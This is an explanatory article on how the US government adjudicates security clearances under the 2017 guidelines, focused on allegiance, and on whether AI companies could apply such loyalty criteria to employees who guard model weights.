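# US security clearance guidelines on allegiance, foreign influence and foreign preference, and whether AI companies could use them

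## How the US government decides on a security clearance, and why AI companies are looking at it

A security clearance is a finding by the United States government that a person is eligible for access to classified information. To decide whether someone qualifies, trained officials compare what investigators have learned about the person with the thirteen published National Security Adjudicative Guidelines, which took effect in June 2017. The first three, on allegiance to the United States, foreign influence and foreign preference, concern loyalty. The rest cover matters such as debt, alcohol use, crime and the handling of protected information.

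Private companies that build advanced AI do most of their work outside the security clearance system. But they own things that foreign governments want, and one employee with the right access could hand them over. In 2026, news organisations reported that several of these companies were teaching staff to recognise spies and hiring former intelligence officers. Whether such a company could also apply the government's loyalty criteria to its own employees depends a good deal on how the criteria work within the government's procedure and what else that procedure provides.

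### From job offer to clearance

The government classifies information by how much harm its disclosure could do to national security: damage for Confidential, serious damage for Secret, and exceptionally grave damage for Top Secret. *The Personnel Vetting Process*, a guide for applicants by Walsh, Beaghley and colleagues, published by the research institute RAND, lists three conditions for access: officials must find the person eligible at the relevant level, the sponsoring agency must grant the clearance, and the person must need the specific information for the job. The guide divides the procedure into six steps. An engineer bound for a Top Secret project would normally go through all of them.

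The process starts with a conditional job offer. The engineer cannot apply alone and needs a sponsor, which must be a government agency or a contractor that the government has already cleared. The sponsor can put the engineer forward only if the job requires access to classified information.

The applicant then fills out a questionnaire, which is long enough that Walsh and colleagues advise starting well before the deadline. Some applicants also give fingerprints, and their investigations cannot begin until the prints arrive. Investigators use the questionnaire answers as leads. Under the *National Security Adjudicative Guidelines* (2017), the directive in which the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI) issued the guidelines, deliberately falsifying an answer is a significant concern in its own right, whatever the lie conceals.

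The sponsoring agency then screens the form. It checks the engineer's credit, identity and citizenship and searches federal financial and law enforcement databases. If nothing alarming turns up, some agencies let the person start work, or grant an interim clearance, while the full inquiry runs. They can withdraw this permission at any time. During 2025 thirteen agencies issued more than 144,000 early approvals to start work, at an average saving of 132 days, by the estimate in the Performance Accountability Council's *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report* for the end of that year. (The council is the interagency body that oversees vetting.)

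In the fourth step, an investigator takes over, usually from the Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA), which conducts more than 95% of federal background investigations. The investigator checks the answers against records and databases, interviews the engineer and people who know them if the clearance level requires it, follows up on gaps and discrepancies, and compiles a case file.

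In adjudication, a trained government official weighs that file against the thirteen guidelines and decides whether the engineer is eligible. Some agencies add requirements, such as a polygraph or a psychological examination. Officials must resolve any doubt in favour of national security, and so against the applicant, yet nearly everyone passes. Perry Russell-Hunter, who directs the Pentagon's office for clearance hearings, told an advisory committee on industrial security in March 2026 that 98% of applications and reinvestigations end favourably, according to the committee's minutes (NISPPAC 2026). That figure is weak evidence of leniency, because it includes people the government had already cleared, and people with a great deal to hide may never apply.

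The last step, continuous vetting, lasts as long as the clearance. Automated checks cover terrorism, foreign travel, suspicious financial activity, criminal activity, credit, public records and whatever else the agency needs. The engineer must also report certain changes in personal circumstances and behaviour that could indicate a risk, including that of colleagues. The Performance Accountability Council reports that the checks produce about 1.13 new alerts requiring action per quarter for every hundred people enrolled. DCSA estimates that they reveal problem behaviour in high-risk posts three years sooner than the old method did.

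Under the old method, clearance holders had a new investigation every five to ten years. DCSA retired that method, with a few exceptions, at the end of June 2026, according to the later edition of the Performance Accountability Council's *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report* (2026). Contractors' staff now update their questionnaire every five years instead, under a rule that Smith described in May in *DCSA Revises Continuous Vetting Requirements for Defense Contractors* (2026).

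### Finding facts and judging them

The fourth and fifth steps, investigation and adjudication, are different jobs, though both can feel like "the background check". ODNI has separate definitions for the agency that may investigate and the agency that may adjudicate. An investigator needs access to records and people, while an adjudicator needs a standard, some training and a file to read.

Investigating an applicant and deciding on the clearance are separate jobs, but the same agency often does both. DCSA, which carries out nearly all the investigations, is also responsible for 85% of the government's national security clearance decisions, according to DCSA's *Personnel Vetting* (2025). The official who decides still works from what the investigator has found.

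Investigation is the longest stage of the clearance process. In the last quarter of fiscal year 2025, agencies took an average of 220 days to complete a high-risk case, the category that includes Top Secret: 12 days to start it, 168 to investigate and 40 to adjudicate. These figures come from a Performance Accountability Council report and deserve some caution. According to the same report, congressional auditors found 86% of agencies' timeliness data to be inaccurate, a third of it by more than 20%. An error of that size would still leave investigation as the longest stage. By the spring of 2026, the average time for initial high-risk investigations had fallen to 82 days.

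Judging a clean file, by contrast, can be nearly mechanical. In 2025 software helped 34 agencies close more than 102,000 of their less complex vetting cases favourably without a full manual review. Human adjudicators are most useful when a file contains something awkward, and they do not all decide such cases alike. Walsh and colleagues point out that one agency may accept a risk that another refuses, because each decides according to its own mission.

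For a private company, this division between investigation and adjudication is most of the problem. The standard is public, so a company could train someone to apply it. But the company would have no investigator, or at least none with a government's reach, and even a careful adjudicator can still make a bad judgement when the file contains too little information.

### The thirteen guidelines and their current status

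The guidelines cover, in order, allegiance to the United States, foreign influence, foreign preference, sexual behaviour, personal conduct, financial considerations, alcohol consumption, drug involvement and substance misuse, psychological conditions, criminal conduct, handling protected information, outside activities, and use of information technology.

The first three guidelines belong together because they all bear on whose interests a person would serve. Allegiance (Guideline A) covers any reason to doubt someone's loyalty to the United States. Foreign influence (Guideline B) covers contacts and interests abroad that might divide a person's loyalty or expose them to pressure or inducement. Foreign preference (Guideline C) covers conduct that shows a preference for another country over the United States. Most of the other ten are about whether a person is reliable, honest and of sound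 judgement. These qualities are separate from loyalty, so an employee with no drinking or debt problems may still be working for a foreign service.

The guidelines on dishonesty and careless handling of secrets would need little rewriting for private use, since any employer has reason to care about both. The loyalty guidelines would need more, because they refer specifically to the United States.

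James Clapper, the Director of National Intelligence, signed the directive on 10 December 2016 and it took effect on 8 June 2017, replacing guidelines that dated from 1997, as the Department of Energy recorded when it updated its own rules. Until then, ordinary clearances and access to Sensitive Compartmented Information (intelligence that agencies hold in closed compartments) had followed different rules. The directive put both under a single text for military, civilian and contractor cases, according to ClearanceJobs' *ODNI Updates Foreign Passport Policy* (2017). It kept the thirteen existing headings but changed the wording beneath them, including the treatment of dual citizens, which ClearanceJobs' *New Security Clearance Requirements Issued* (2017) listed first among the changes.

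As of December 2026, there is no public sign that anyone has revised the guidelines or formally proposed to. The Pentagon's appeal board was still deciding cases under them in February (Defense Office of Hearings and Appeals, *ISCR Case No. 25-00026*, 2026). In March, an ODNI official told the industrial security committee that two policies were awaiting the Director's signature, one on sharing insider threat information and one on extra clearances for certain personnel. Neither would change the guidelines. The Performance Accountability Council's account of reforms through June lists new forms, new investigative products and the end of periodic reinvestigations, but no new adjudicative criteria. ODNI could still have an early draft that documents like these would not mention.

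The vetting process around the guidelines has changed much more than the guidelines themselves. ODNI's *Security Executive Agent* page lists common principles for applying adjudicative standards, issued in July 2022. A single Personnel Vetting Questionnaire is slowly replacing three forms used for over thirty years. In April 2026, the FBI became the first agency approved to investigate under updated standards.

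### What AI companies protect, and why their staff fall outside

The most obvious thing to steal from an AI company is its model weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone who copies them can run the model without paying to train it. Companies also have unreleased models, the code that builds and tests models, and knowledge of research methods, including which ones the staff have tried, which worked, and how to repeat them.

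A company can lock away model weights because they are files, but methods are harder to contain because people have to share them to work. Five people familiar with OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, told Reuters in a report carried by NDTV in November 2026 that anyone there with access to the code could see the details of many projects unrelated to their own job. They also said the company had kept much of its research documentation on GitHub and Slack, two widely used services for sharing code and messages. OpenAI answered that it keeps its model weights and much of its most sensitive work elsewhere under strict controls, and that it has restricted access further. Even on the company's account, many employees must know things that a rival would pay for. Security staff call such people insiders, meaning that their jobs give them authorised access to what the organisation protects. A sensitive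 role at an AI company is one in which a single insider could steal, leak or damage model weights or unreleased systems.

Almost none of this is classified. Information becomes classified only when the government determines, under the executive order on classification or the Atomic Energy Act, that it must be protected from disclosure. A company's trade secrets can be worth billions of dollars and never go through that process. The people who guard them have no classified information to see, so they have no grounds for a clearance and no agency has a reason to sponsor one.

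The directive also covers "sensitive positions", whose holders could do material harm to national security whether or not they see anything classified. That description seems to fit someone who looks after a frontier model's weights. But ODNI's definition includes only positions "within or in support of an agency", which excludes an engineer who looks after a commercial product. Employees who work on government contracts can qualify, and their number may grow, since a presidential memorandum of June 2026 aims to speed up the use of AI in national security agencies (Edwards, 2026, *Trump Issues AI National Security Directive*).

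Congress has considered helping the companies in a different way. The Senate Intelligence Committee's *Report to Accompany S. 4615, Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026) describes a three-year pilot in which the National Security Agency would share intelligence and threat information with leading AI developers. The information could help a company recognize threats, but the pilot would not vet the company's staff.

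Meanwhile, the companies have been building their own defences. According to a Wall Street Journal report carried by Mint in October 2026, OpenAI's training sessions include the story of a spy who befriends an employee at a playground and asks about work. Trainers tell staff not to wear the company's logo outside the office, to use privacy screens on their laptops on public transport, to wipe whiteboards in case someone has recruited the cleaners, and in some sessions to beware of seduction by foreign agents. Staff at Google and at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, have received similar warnings. OpenAI's training began before federal agents arrested one of its engineers that month over a recorder hidden in a conference room. The company had already put Paul Nakasone, a former director of the National Security Agency, on its board in 2024, and Anthropic has added a former deputy director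 of the CIA to its national security advisory council. According to *Help wanted*, a Reuters report in The Straits Times, both companies were advertising for investigators or threat analysts by November 2026, and specialists in counterintelligence, who detect and obstruct spies, could mostly expect between $200,000 and $500,000 a year.

Most of this training prepares loyal employees to resist outsiders. It gives a company no way to decide which employees to trust with a sensitive role, which is the decision adjudicators make for the government. The reports do not describe any company applying the federal guidelines to that decision, though former intelligence officials know the guidelines well and might turn to them. An immediate difficulty would be that OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google all employ large numbers of foreign nationals, many of whom openly and lawfully owe allegiance to another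 country.

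## Whole-person assessment: how facts about a life become a decision

Adjudicators use the same method for all thirteen guidelines, whether the concern is a cousin in a foreign army or an unpaid credit card bill. The method is easier to follow when the issue is debt rather than loyalty, because people rarely dispute whether a debt exists.

ODNI calls this assessment the whole-person concept. An adjudicator examines a long enough stretch of someone's life and weighs all the available, reliable information about it, favourable and unfavourable, past and present. To approve a clearance, the adjudicator must affirmatively find that the person is "an acceptable security risk", so an adjudicator who finishes the file undecided cannot approve it.

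### The order of reasoning

Each guideline first states a concern, which explains why a certain kind of fact bears on someone's fitness to keep secrets. It then lists disqualifying conditions, which are facts that may count against a person, and mitigating conditions, which are facts that may offset them. Neither list decides a case automatically, because a fact that fits a disqualifying condition may turn out not to matter, and a mitigating condition that applies may not be enough.

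After matching the file to these lists, the adjudicator considers nine general factors, such as how recent the conduct was and why the person did it, and then asks whether any doubt remains. ODNI does not require this exact order, but an excuse is hard to judge before the adjudicator has identified the conduct it is meant to excuse.

What each side has to show changes as the case proceeds. During the investigation, the applicant's main duty is to answer questions. The Department of Defense's *Defense Industrial Personnel Security Clearance Review Program* (1992), the directive for contractors' staff, requires applicants to answer relevant questions fully and truthfully. If they refuse, the director of the hearings office can stop the case and revoke any clearance they already hold.

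If the government intends to refuse a clearance, it must give specific reasons. When an applicant contests them, the government's lawyer must produce evidence for any fact the applicant disputes. The applicant must explain or mitigate whatever facts remain, and has the final burden of persuading the judge that a clearance would be clearly consistent with the national interest.

The government has a lighter burden of proof than a prosecutor. Under the guideline on criminal conduct, a credible allegation can count as evidence of a crime even if the person was never charged. The person has some protection, because the absence of reliable evidence that they committed the offence is a mitigating condition.

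### A case about debt

Suppose a technician at a defence contractor applies for a Secret clearance. The conditions that apply to her come from the actual guideline on finances.

Four years ago, at 33, she fell ill and spent nine months out of work. She ran up $42,000 in debt, $30,000 of it to a hospital and the rest on credit cards. She also failed to file tax returns for that year and the next. She has since found a steady job, filed both returns, and paid $400 a month towards the debt for fourteen months. She listed all of it on her questionnaire.

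The concern is that someone who does not pay debts may lack self-control or be unwilling to follow rules, and that someone short of money may do something illegal to get it. Three disqualifying conditions apply to her: inability to pay debts, a history of not meeting financial obligations, and failure to file tax returns. She admits the facts, so the government does not have to prove them.

She then has to mitigate them. One condition covers debts that arose from causes largely beyond a person's control, including job loss and medical emergencies, but only if the person "acted responsibly under the circumstances". Her hospital bill clearly meets the first requirement. Her months of payments help with the second, and also with a separate condition for people who have started repaying in good faith and kept it up. An adjudicator would want to see bank records, and might ask whether she began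 paying before or after she decided to apply.

The tax returns are harder to excuse, since losing a job does not prevent anyone from filing. For these she needs another mitigating condition, which covers people who have made arrangements with the tax authority and are keeping to them.

The nine factors then put the conduct in context:

- Nature, extent and seriousness: she owes a lot, but mostly to a hospital. The missing returns are worse, because the law required her to file them.
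- Circumstances, including whether she knew what she was doing: she knew that the returns were due.
- Frequency and recency: she missed two years running, and the later deadline passed two years ago.
- Age and maturity at the time: she was in her thirties, so youth explains nothing.
- Voluntariness: she did not choose the illness, but she did choose not to file.
- Rehabilitation and other lasting changes: she has filed the returns and made fourteen payments.
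- Motive: she was afraid of a tax bill she could not pay, and never hid any income.
- Exposure to pressure: she still owes $36,400, so money might tempt her. Blackmail would be difficult, because the government already knows about the debts.
- Likelihood of recurrence: a steady job makes a repeat less likely, though another illness could undo her progress.

The guidelines would allow a reasonable adjudicator to approve her, or to refuse her on the grounds that a person who ignored the tax authority for two years would ignore security rules too.

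If she had left the debts off the questionnaire to hide them, the guideline on personal conduct would also apply, because deliberately concealing relevant facts on a security form is a disqualifying condition. Her fourteen months of payments would not mitigate the concealment. She would need to show, for instance, that she had corrected the form promptly and in good faith before anyone confronted her, or that she had left the debts out on the advice of a lawyer or of someone whose job was to advise her on the process.

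Past decisions suggest that this would hurt her more than the debts did. In *An Analysis of Clearance Review Decisions*, Crawford, Youpa and Hagan (2000) examined 920 contractor cases that the Defense Office of Hearings and Appeals decided between November 1996 and February 2000. They worked at or for PERSEREC, the Pentagon's research centre on personnel security, and were responding to a USA Today article that accused the office of clearing people it should have refused. The office refused 93% of the 289 applicants whose cases involved falsification, 81% of the 150 with felonies and 79% of the 66 whose cases involved tax evasion. The categories overlap, so some of the tax evaders had probably lied as well.

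The pattern was similar across all 920 cases. Judges cited financial problems only slightly more often in refusals (22%) than in approvals (17%). But they cited personal conduct, the guideline that covers dishonesty, in nearly half of the refusals and only about one in seven approvals. They decided these cases under the older 1997 guidelines, which used the same nine factors.

### What the doubt rule asks for

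An adjudicator may approve a clearance only if the facts show that it is clearly consistent with national security, and must resolve any doubt against the applicant. In a criminal trial, by contrast, doubt helps the accused, because the prosecution must prove guilt beyond reasonable doubt. In most civil cases, a claimant wins by showing that something is more likely true than not, a standard called the balance of probabilities.

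To see the difference, imagine an adjudicator who is 80% confident that the technician would be a safe choice. On the balance of probabilities she would win comfortably. A criminal court would not come close to convicting someone on a 20% chance of guilt. Under the doubt rule, the same 20% could be enough to refuse her. (The percentages are only for illustration. ODNI does not set any.)

Doubt in a clearance case also differs from doubt at a trial because the adjudicator has to predict what someone might do rather than establish what they did, and no amount of evidence can settle such a prediction. The government presumably puts the risk of error on the applicant because a mistaken approval could do far more harm than a mistaken refusal, which makes one person lose a job.

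About 98% of decisions are favourable, so adjudicators cannot be applying "any doubt" literally, which would exclude everyone because nobody's future conduct is certain. They must be looking for doubt that arises from something definite in the file and remains after mitigating conditions are considered. ODNI also limits what can create doubt. An agency may not act against someone solely because of a polygraph examiner's technical reading, or draw a negative inference solely from mental health counselling. Under the personal conduct guideline, a concern can be mitigated if the information was unsubstantiated or came from a questionable source.

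### Why the method is not a score or a list of bars

A points system would be simpler than whole-person assessment. An agency could deduct three points for a default, add two for a repayment plan, and refuse clearance to anyone below some total. Applicants could predict their results, and two adjudicators with the same file would reach the same decision.

ODNI gives no weights to the nine factors and sets no passing mark. One serious matter can be enough for refusal, even if it is old and never happened again. Several minor ones, each too small to matter under its own guideline, can together suggest poor judgement. According to GAO's *DOD Personnel* (2001), a report by Congress's audit office, Pentagon officials had written a more detailed desk reference for adjudicators. They did not make its use compulsory because they were concerned that people might tick off its entries instead of thinking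 about all the facts.

The software that closes clean files is closer to a fixed rule. PERSEREC's *Past Achievements* describes one such system, in use for Secret-level cases from 2009. DHRA, the Pentagon personnel agency that includes PERSEREC, claims that the system made clearance decisions more consistent. That is plausible for clean files, because the software treats them all alike.

There are also a few true bars, most of which come from a 2008 law, the Bond Amendment. No agency may clear a current unlawful user of controlled substances or an addict, and no official can waive this. Three other facts bar people only from the most restricted categories of information: a conviction that led to at least a year in prison, a dishonourable discharge from the armed forces, and a legal finding of mental incompetence. For these three, the adjudicator still assesses the case as normal and can recommend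 a waiver if the person would otherwise have passed.

The FBI recently made a similar change in its own hiring, which is separate from the clearance decision. Scripps News' *FBI to consider some applicants with history of prostitution* (2026) reported in August that the bureau's guidance is now to consider the context of some applicants' past encounters with prostitution instead of disqualifying them automatically.

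### Approval with a warning or with conditions

If the technician's debts worry the adjudicator but are not serious enough to justify refusal, the adjudicator can recommend approval with a warning that she may lose her clearance if she has similar trouble in future. She would have full eligibility, with the warning on record.

An exception is for more serious cases, where the information would justify refusal but the agency believes it can manage the specific risk. The technician's exception would probably be what ODNI calls a condition, meaning that she gets the clearance but accepts extra security measures because she has only partly mitigated the problem. ODNI's examples include extra monitoring, limits on access, counselling and regular financial statements, the last of which would suit her well.

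A different sort of exception, the waiver, allows an agency to approve someone despite substantial problems that would normally rule the person out, if the benefit clearly outweighs the security concerns. None of the nine factors in the ordinary judgement is about how useful the applicant is, so the government weighs usefulness only through this procedure, which officials must approve and record. A company deciding about a star researcher would probably find it hard to keep the researcher's usefulness separate from the security risk.

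ODNI also provides exceptions for overdue reinvestigations and for gaps in the investigation, such as six months or more of the past five years that investigators did not cover at all. Agencies must record every exception in government databases.

### How far adjudicators agree

ODNI asks adjudicators to finish with an "overall common sense judgment". One objection is that common sense varies. A strict adjudicator can focus on the technician's missing tax returns while a lenient one focuses on her fourteen payments, and both can cite the guidelines accurately. Her clearance might then depend on who reviewed her file.

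Psychologists call this kind of variation noise. *Judgements about loyalty* (Malmgren and Dahl, 2025) measured it among 58 people who conduct vetting interviews for the Swedish defence industry. Each participant read five fictional files of about eight pages. The files differed only in the applicant's sex, the country the applicant had ties to (Sweden alone, or also Britain, Germany, Brazil or Thailand) and whether those ties came from birth, parents or marriage. Participants said whether each file contained anything relevant to security, then rated the applicant's loyalty on seven-point scales.

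Swedish guidance treats foreign ties as relevant, and 232 of the 290 files the participants read contained a foreign tie. The participants found relevant information in only 48% of the files. Their loyalty ratings also varied, and much of the variation came from some participants being generally harsher than others. In the researchers' model, the standard deviation was 0.75 for general harshness and between 0.14 and 0.43 for individual reactions to particular countries. Malmgren and Dahl conclude that two evaluators could judge the same file differently.

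That seems right for the system they studied, but the numbers may not apply to the United States. Most of the participants were recruiters rather than security specialists, and they gave ratings instead of deciding on clearances. They also work without a scoring guide or any formal effort to align their standards. American adjudicators have detailed lists of conditions and may agree more often.

The American evidence is older and less direct. Besides the contractor cases, Crawford and colleagues looked at 742 cases of military and civilian government staff who had appealed against an unfavourable decision. An administrative judge heard each person and made a recommendation, and a three-member board made the final decision. The judge and the board agreed about 80% of the time, but this overstates how consistent their judgments were. The board had the judge's written reasons, so its view was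 not independent. Both also refused most people, so they would have agreed about 57% of the time even if each had decided at random at its own refusal rate.

When the boards disagreed with the judges, the boards were usually stricter. They refused 120 of the 271 people the judges wanted to approve, but approved only 32 of the 471 the judges wanted to refuse. The doubt rule would produce roughly this pattern if two sets of officials read the same file and either could find a doubt. These were all contested cases, so the boards and judges must agree much more often on ordinary files.

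Defenders of the system can reply that others can check how judges use their common sense. For contractors' staff, the final notice must state whether the official found for or against the applicant on each allegation. The hearings office publishes its decisions with the names removed, so lawyers and later judges can compare them. An appeal board can also reverse a judge whose conclusions are arbitrary or unsupported by the evidence.

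In the contractor cases, the appeal board overturned 21 of the 38 approvals that the government appealed, but only 2 of the 133 refusals that applicants appealed. Part of the gap probably comes from selection, since the government appealed only 14% of the approvals and presumably chose the weakest. The board looks for legal and factual errors and does not ask whether another judge would have decided differently, so two judges could reach opposite conclusions about the technician and both decisions might survive an appeal.

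Published decisions also cover a very small part of the system. In the late 1990s, judges at the hearings office reviewed about 295 contractor cases a year, while the Pentagon issued more than 308,000 clearances in 1998. Applicants do not appeal approvals, so an adjudicator who is too lenient may never have to defend a decision to anyone outside the agency.

Auditors have sometimes reviewed those approvals. GAO sampled 404 of about 3,800 Top Secret cases that six Pentagon offices had decided in May 2000. It estimated that adjudicators had failed to document significant adverse facts in the file in 33% of all the cases, and that in 16% there were adverse facts and nothing to mitigate them. The problem that adjudicators most often neither recorded nor mitigated was wealth that the person's income could not explain, which is worrying because payments to a spy could look the same.

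The audit tested records rather than agreement, so some adjudicators may have weighed these facts properly without writing them down, but nobody could check. Nearly half of the adjudicators had taken no courses at the Pentagon's security academy since 1995, and only two of the six offices kept complete records of their reasoning. The Pentagon accepted the findings and promised better guidance, training and quality checks.

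The problem remained eight years later. The Washington Times (2009) reported that another GAO audit had found that one in four of the previous year's Top Secret approvals had no record of why officials had approved the applicant despite significant adverse information. Foreign influence was among the most common concerns in those files. GAO's *Personnel Security Clearances* (2014) found that the Pentagon and the Department of Homeland Security could not determine from their data how many people had received a proposal to revoke their eligibility.

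Training rules are firmer now that the *Federal Personnel Vetting Management Standards*, from ODNI and the Office of Personnel Management (OPM), require agencies to train their adjudicators to national standards. A company that adopted the method would start with no past decisions to guide its adjudicators. It would have to record and keep its reasons from the first case to make later decisions consistent.

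## Allegiance: how far it is judged by acts and how far by opinions

Adjudicators can check an applicant's finances against bills and bank statements, but they have no similar records for loyalty. ODNI acknowledges this in Guideline A: "There is no positive test for allegiance, but there are negative indicators." Adjudicators therefore look for reasons to doubt applicants' loyalty and do not require them to prove it. An oath would be little proof, since a spy would swear it too.

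"Any reason to suspect" a person's allegiance is enough to call into question their willingness to protect secrets. ODNI's indicators are taking part in or supporting acts against the United States, placing another country's welfare or interests above American ones, and breaking the law in a way that harms stated US interests. Henderson (2019), who writes for applicants about clearances, notes that the wording about another country was added in 2017 and says it would fit better under foreign preference.

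The 1997 version, *Guideline A—Allegiance to the United States* in the Code of Federal Regulations, began with a stricter-sounding requirement that an individual be "of unquestioned allegiance". Guideline A no longer contains that sentence, but ODNI's general introduction to all thirteen guidelines still requires people to be "unquestionably loyal to the United States".

The introduction and the guideline seem to conflict, because nobody can show unquestionable loyalty without some positive test of it. They are consistent if "unquestionably" means that no serious question remains once the adjudicator has finished. On that reading, a person who has never been investigated would also look loyal.

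### Acts, speech and sympathy

People who defend the guideline sometimes describe it as a judgement of conduct rather than opinion. The current disqualifying conditions only partly bear this out. They are:

- involvement in sabotage, espionage, treason, terrorism or sedition against the United States, or supporting, advocating or training for any of these;
- association or sympathy with people who are committing or attempting such acts;
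- association or sympathy with people or organisations that advocate, threaten or use force, or use other illegal or unconstitutional means, for certain purposes. These are to overthrow or influence government at any level, to stop officials doing their jobs, to take revenge for perceived wrongs by government, and to prevent others from exercising their legal rights.

Sabotage, espionage and training for terrorism are acts, while advocacy is speech. Support could be either, since a person can support a bombing by paying for it or by praising it.

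Association usually involves doing something, such as joining a group or going to its meetings, but someone can sympathise with a violent movement without ever meeting a member or giving it money. The guideline treats such sympathy as a condition that may disqualify them, so to that extent people can be judged by their opinions.

Adjudicators have to infer sympathy from what people say, read or display. ClearanceJobs warned clearance holders in 2017 that just "liking" a social media group run by a terrorist organisation could raise an allegiance issue. Liking a group is an act, but it matters here only as evidence of what the person thinks.

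The main limit on these conditions is that they require a link to unlawful means. An employee who admires people planning to attack an army base meets at least one condition, but an employee who thinks that the president is a fool, or that the country should abolish its army, meets none. Whether an opinion counts depends on what it is about, and the conditions do not mention ordinary political disagreement.

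Even so, the last condition is very wide if read literally, because it covers any illegal means of influencing any state or local government. If tenants trespass in a town hall to protest against rents, they are using illegal means to influence a local government, so a software engineer who agrees with them would have "sympathy" of the kind described. The published decisions are far less strict than that, but only because officials apply the condition with more restraint than its text requires.

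The conditions were narrower in 1997. The first covered involvement in the acts themselves and did not mention support, training or advocacy. Another applied only to applicants who were involved in unlawful activities to prevent others from exercising their rights, whereas sympathy with people involved in such activities is now enough to raise a concern.

Four conditions can mitigate the concern. The first is that the person did not know of the unlawful aims and broke off contact on learning of them. The second is that the involvement was humanitarian and permitted by US law. The third is that the involvement was brief and came from curiosity or academic interest, so a doctoral student who spent a few months on an extremist forum for a thesis would have a good case. The fourth is that the circumstances were so unusual, or so much time has passed, that the involvement is unlikely to recur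 and does not cast doubt on the person now.

One of these mitigating conditions was broader in 1997, when it covered anyone involved only with the "lawful or humanitarian aspects" of an organisation. Someone who had edited the lawful newsletter of a group with a violent wing could have relied on it. Under the current wording, the involvement must be both lawful and humanitarian, and editing a newsletter is probably not humanitarian.

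Henderson explains that the First Amendment also protects criticism of government policy, and even abstract advocacy of violent revolution unless it seeks to incite imminent unlawful action. He concludes that merely voicing opposition is not a security concern, except in military personnel, who must meet a higher standard. But protection from criminal punishment for speech does not by itself entitle someone to see classified information. ODNI's list of characteristics on which the government does not discriminate in clearance decisions includes race, religion and national origin, but not political opinion.

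### The loyalty programmes

Much of this language goes back to the early Cold War. In March 1947 President Truman ordered loyalty checks on federal civilian employees and applicants. One ground for suspicion was "sympathetic association" with any organisation the Attorney General had designated as totalitarian, fascist, communist or subversive. At first a loyalty board needed reasonable grounds to believe a person was disloyal. In 1951 Truman lowered the standard to a reasonable doubt about the person's loyalty.

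Boards often looked for evidence of sympathy in lawful opinions. Dorothy Bailey, a training officer at the US Employment Service, lost her job because of accusations by informants whose names even the board did not know. At her hearing, a questioner asked whether she had written to the Red Cross about its segregation of donated blood by race. A view on segregation is relevant to loyalty only if one assumes that communists held it and that people who agreed with them on this probably shared their other views.

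In 1953 President Eisenhower replaced Truman's programme with an order requiring that a person's employment be "clearly consistent with the interests of the national security", which is nearly the test adjudicators apply today. The order listed loyalty alongside drunkenness, drug addiction, dishonesty and "sexual perversion", a term officials used to dismiss gay employees. It had separate grounds for acts such as espionage, for advocating violent overthrow, and for sympathetic association. ODNI still cites the order, as amended, among the authorities for the guidelines.

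The guidelines' phrase "association or sympathy" is slightly broader than "sympathetic association", the phrase used in the orders of 1947 and 1953, because it requires either contact or feeling rather than both.

In the best-known case of the period, a board of the Atomic Energy Commission heard charges in 1954 against J. Robert Oppenheimer, who had led the laboratory that designed the first atomic bombs. The charges included having many communist friends and relatives in the 1930s and 1940s, telling security officers a false story in 1943, and opposing a crash programme to build the hydrogen bomb. The board found that he was a loyal citizen but recommended, by two votes to one, that he be denied access to secrets.

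The majority reasoned partly that his conduct over the hydrogen bomb had been disturbing. He had mainly given the government advice, which was his job. The commission then voted four to one against him and said that it relied on defects of character and on his associations, not on his opinions about the bomb. The commissioners may not have been able to separate those grounds from his opinions, since the dispute over the bomb was a major cause of the hearing.

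In December 2022, 55 years after Oppenheimer died, Energy Secretary Jennifer Granholm annulled the decision. She found that the commission had broken its own rules and that evidence of bias and unfairness had accumulated since.

The Supreme Court dealt with association more directly in *United States v. Robel* (1967). Eugene Robel, a member of the Communist Party, had worked as a machinist at a Seattle shipyard for more than ten years, apparently without incident. After the government designated the yard a defence facility, prosecutors charged him under a 1950 law that made it a crime for members of certain communist organisations to work at such facilities.

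The Court ruled for Robel by six votes to two. The law applied to active and passive members, whether or not they knew of the party's unlawful aims, agreed with them, or held sensitive jobs. The majority concluded that this made mere association a crime and violated the First Amendment. It accepted that Congress could keep people who would do harm out of sensitive defence jobs, but said that Congress had to write a narrower law to do so.

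Guideline A draws some of the distinctions that the 1950 law lacked. Applicants can answer a concern by showing that they did not know a group's aims or were only slightly involved, and the guidelines apply only to people who would see classified information or hold sensitive positions. But the doubt rule still counts against applicants who once belonged to a group that raises concern and cannot fully explain why. *Robel* concerned a criminal law, and courts have since left the government wide discretion over clearances.

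### What judges have made of it

Guideline A rarely appears in the contractor cases that the Pentagon's hearings office publishes. In May 2017 ClearanceJobs reported that the office's website had no allegiance decisions. Henderson wrote in September 2019 that no judge there had decided an allegiance case in 22 years, although a judge had done so three weeks earlier. ClearanceJobs' *Contractor Overcomes QAnon and Three-Percenter Concerns to Get Clearance* counted only two in what appears to have been 2023.

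Few allegiance cases reach a judge, even though the government may often worry about loyalty. Henderson explains that investigators who find credible evidence of, say, espionage usually close the background check and refer the case to a criminal or counterintelligence agency. Most of what the public would call disloyalty also comes under foreign influence or foreign preference. The cases that judges do decide tend to be odd or ambiguous, so they help show what conduct or opinions are disqualifying but are a poor guide to how many disloyal people apply.

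One applicant acted against the country's interests without any sign of believing in the cause. ClearanceJobs' *A DOHA Appeal Involving Rarely Used Allegiance Guideline* describes a contractor who let a woman move money through his bank account. He received $15,000 four times and sent on $14,500 each time. He realized that it was money laundering but continued because he wanted the money. After the bank froze the account, the Secret Service told him that the funds had gone to ISIS. He later answered "no" to a question on his questionnaire about association with anyone furthering terrorism, and changed his story about where the money had gone. The judge refused him a clearance under both the allegiance and personal conduct guidelines.

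The August 2019 case, *ISCR Case No. 16-03256* (Murphy, 2019), was nearly the reverse. It concerned a man who had joined a white supremacist organisation in 2000, recruited for it, and become its vice-president and treasurer in 2012. The organisation's website called the US government a "malignant monster" and the most dangerous enemy the white race had ever known. The government's lawyers argued that this was advocacy of sedition and violent overthrow.

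Murphy found the website abhorrent but too vague to amount to either, because it contained no plan or specific call to overthrow the government. The applicant testified that the group expelled members for illegal activity, and the government had no evidence that members had used violence. Murphy wrote that the result might have been different with such evidence. Even a leading role in a racist organisation was therefore not enough to establish a concern under Guideline A.

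Murphy still refused the man a clearance under the personal conduct guideline. Murphy treated his membership and leadership as evidence of poor judgement, while acknowledging that no rule forbids associating with such groups. Murphy was particularly troubled that the man had waited until after a security interview in 2000 to join, so that he would have nothing to declare. The man also had old convictions, including one for painting racist slurs and Nazi references on a black church in 1994.

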